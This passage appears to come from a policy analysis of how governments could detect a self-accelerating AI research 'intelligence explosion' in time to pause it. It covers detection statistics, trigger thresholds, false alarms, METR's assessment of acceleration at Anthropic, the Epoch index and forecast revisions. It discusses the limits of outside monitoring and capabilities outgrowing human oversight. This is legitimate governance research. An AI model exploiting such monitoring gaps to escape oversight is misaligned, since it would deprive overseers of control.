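Even a clearly defined trigger can be hard to observe. In the example, if growth is steady and doublings take 4.5 months on average, 53 percent of doublings will take 3.4 months or less by chance. If the expected time has fallen to 3.4 months, the share rises only to 63 percent. By the time such a doubling is complete, it is too late to start the pause.

Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer must see to tell accelerating growth from steady growth. Their observer knows exactly when each improvement arrives, how fast they arrived at the start, and how strong the acceleration would be. The observer waits for a fixed number of improvements and then decides once, with at most a 5 percent chance of error in either direction. The table uses ε = 0.39.

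| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left | Range of months left (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 9.4–10.8 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4–6.9 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 0.9–2.8 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 |

The six-month pause works only if progress comes in small steps. Even with steps of 10 percent, the pause comes slightly too late on average. If each step is a doubling, the observer becomes confident only after progress is ten times as fast as it was at the start.

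The number of improvements needed follows an approximate formula for small steps:

n ≈ 3.2 / ℓ^(2/3), where ℓ = ε · ln(1 + h)

Here h is the size of an improvement, such as 0.01 for 1 percent, and ℓ is how much each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate. The two kinds of growth look almost the same at first, so the evidence builds up slowly, and then in proportion to ℓ²n³. When improvements are bigger, the observer has to see fewer of them, but each one uses up more of the remaining time.

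A real observer would not know the starting rate. Li and colleagues suggest, without proof, that not knowing it raises the number of improvements needed by about 59 percent. For steps of 10 percent, the average time left would then drop from 5.6 months to about 3 months.

If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number of observations is enough, since a weak enough acceleration looks just like steady growth. A government therefore has to choose the smallest acceleration it wants to detect.

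These limits apply to an observer who sees only the timing of improvements. Inspectors inside a company could also see how much of the research is done by AI and how the company uses its chips, so they might recognise an acceleration sooner, which is a good argument for giving them access.

Even with exact parameters, the date of the runaway would be hard to predict. In Li and colleagues' model, the standard deviation of the time left is a fixed fraction of its expected value, however close the runaway is. That fraction is 37 percent when improvements double efficiency. Triggers should therefore be tied to the current doubling time rather than a calendar date.

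### False alarms, missed alarms and early preparation

A sensitive trigger produces false alarms, and repeated testing adds to them. If a government tests for acceleration every quarter and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over three years is 46 percent, assuming the tests are independent. Raising the trigger level reduces false alarms but makes the government more likely to notice a real acceleration too late.

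The right balance between missed and false alarms depends on how harmful each is. If a missed alarm is ten times as harmful as a false one, the government should act once the probability of a real acceleration exceeds one in eleven, or about 9 percent. That threshold may be acceptable for an audit, but would be hard to defend for a pause that shuts down much of an industry.

Two triggers can help the government respond faster. At the lower one, it drafts the legal orders, places inspectors in companies and tests ways to verify a pause. At the higher one, it orders the pause. If this preparation cut the response time from six months to two, detection would come in time for improvements that each raised efficiency by 10 percent, but would still come too late on average if each improvement doubled efficiency.

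Secrecy can also delay an alarm until it is already time to act, according to the 2026 forum proposal for exploratory modelling. The proposal recommends preparing for many scenarios, most of which will never happen. This is expensive, so the cheapest preparations, and those useful in the most scenarios, should come first.

A response can also grow gradually with the signpost, so nobody has to declare an emergency. Li and colleagues consider a rule that moves part of the automated workforce from capability research to other work, such as safety. If the share moved is always half, the runaway still happens but takes about 2.6 times as long. If the share rises as software improves, reaching 47 percent when software is ten times as good as at the start and 85 percent when it is a thousand times as good, the runaway becomes steady exponential growth.

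This rule requires measuring how good the software is, but not detecting an acceleration. It depends on the returns to research, r. The shares above are for r = 1.39, and at r = 2 they would have to be 68 and 97 percent. Steady growth also doesn't guarantee safety. Li and colleagues give an example in which capabilities still outgrow human oversight.

### What outsiders can see

Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their new systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. Existing reporting laws either don't properly cover this internal use or don't specify what to report. Chan and colleagues want standard reports on the share of research contributions that AI produces and on the pace of algorithmic progress. They don't define exactly what would count as the start of an intelligence explosion, so a law would need triggers based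 on specific measurements.

Evidence can take months to reach the public. One of the unreleased models in METR's assessment of Anthropic finished training in July 2026, according to The Indian Express. METR published its findings on November 5, more than three months later, whereas the example above left 1.4 months for measuring and deciding.

Public data alone could have hidden the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models rule this out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated its own acceleration at 1.7-fold and that METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

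Even with this access, METR was unsure how to read the evidence and wouldn't be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

That range spans the trigger in the example. If software efficiency sped up by the same factor, its doubling time would drop from 4.5 months to 3.5 months at the low end and 1.5 months at the high end. This would be enough to justify the cheap preparations at a lower trigger, but it would not mean that a runaway was months away, because in the model AI does all the research, while at Anthropic people still direct it.

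Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, already includes a trigger, a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Mowshowitz, METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company appears to have crossed it. ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy. A few weeks is a long time if the response has to be in place within months, so a plan should also name who decides whether a trigger has been reached and set a deadline for the decision.

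### A record score on the Epoch index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a good candidate for a public signpost because it covers many companies. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the earlier trend. The previous record was 169, and the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equalled about four months of progress at the old pace.

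A straight line on this index already means exponential growth. In the AI Futures Project's model, for example, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. Self-acceleration would make the line increasingly steep, which can't be detected from a single score. The record also stays flat between releases and then jumps, so even steady progress produces occasional scores above the trend. On November 17, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. That makes it less likely that the record was a fluke, but two similar scores within days of each other are still little evidence about the slope.

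A lasting increase in the slope could have causes other than AI research by AI, such as larger training runs, more staff, a new training method or a focus on the skills that benchmarks test. Growth in the index had already sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. AI research by AI is very unlikely to have caused that, since Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code as late as January 2025.

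METR ruled out faster compute growth as the cause of the apparent acceleration at Anthropic, but its baseline may be too low. According to Infobae, METR cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

Under Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, progress sustains itself only if each point gained raises research effort by 15 percent, so the five-point gain would have to double research effort. The index doesn't measure research effort, so a government could use it as an early warning and require a second measurement, taken inside the companies, before an expensive response.

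### The AI Futures Project's revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project published three forecast updates in 2026 and explained the reasons for each. The table tracks Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Faster growth in METR's time horizon |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | New ways to estimate the date |
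| November 2026 | Focus moved to a later milestone | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives reasons for the April change. METR had released a new version of its measurements, and new models continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. He made the second revision because Claude Opus 4.6, a new Anthropic model, had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, that revision alone moves the date by about six months, or a third of the total change. Eli Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, to mid 2030.

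The August forecast added two methods, one based on coding uplift and one on AI companies' revenue. For Kokotajlo, both gave roughly the same date as the time-horizon method, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the parameters for all three methods. The team acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. The forecasters still disagreed widely. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gives Lifland's median as January 2030, with an 80 percent range from June 2027 to October 2070.

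The team also used its own scenario, *AI 2027*, as a signpost by comparing real progress with the scenario's pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress at about 65 percent of that pace, and later revised this to about 75 percent. The figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging over categories of predictions gave 58 to 66 percent, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75 percent, and their median was 84 percent. Anyone who uses such a score as a trigger should choose the formula beforehand.

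The November update came five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4 percent chance. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would choose on its own over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

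Lifland and colleagues concluded that a pause or substantial slowdown of frontier development was urgent. The evidence behind the revision is serious, but most of it comes from a single, heavily redacted assessment of one company.

### Updating a range or changing the model

The April revision mostly changed parameter values and left the model's structure alone. In an exploratory study, an analyst can make such a change by moving the bounds of a range or reweighting existing runs, then quickly check whether the policies still rank in the same order.

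The August revision also changed the model, for example by adding simulated training runs. According to the AI Futures Project, this lets the model estimate the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. After a change like this, the model has to be run again, and the new results can reveal ways for a policy to fail that the old model could not represent.

In November, the team first kept the model and discarded every run that did not match the 1.7-fold speed-up. The remaining runs gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. That date moved later when the team also required runs to match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid 2028. Although METR's report prompted all of these estimates, they differed by more than a year.

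Filtering assumes that the model is right and only its parameters are uncertain. If fewer than 4 percent of 10,000 runs survive, fewer than 400 remain, and all of them come from the edges of the ranges, where modellers usually have the least evidence. Such a low share is also a sign that the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

The measurement could be wrong too. If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies an AI-driven speed-up between about 1.2 and 2.6. An exploratory study should keep the runs that match any value in that range, not just those near 1.7.

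A plan can set rules in advance for responding to new observations. If an observation falls within the middle 90 percent of the runs, the analyst updates the ranges. If it falls outside, the analyst checks the measurement and then reviews the equations. Even a correct model would fail this test one time in ten, so a single failure should lead to a review but not automatically to a new model.

New data could widen the ranges. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said it expected another year of data to reduce, on average, its uncertainty about when the Automated Coder would arrive. But it said evidence for a later date could increase that uncertainty by spreading the probability over more years. A government that planned to wait until forecasters agreed might therefore wait longer if progress slowed, and have no time left to act if progress then suddenly sped up.
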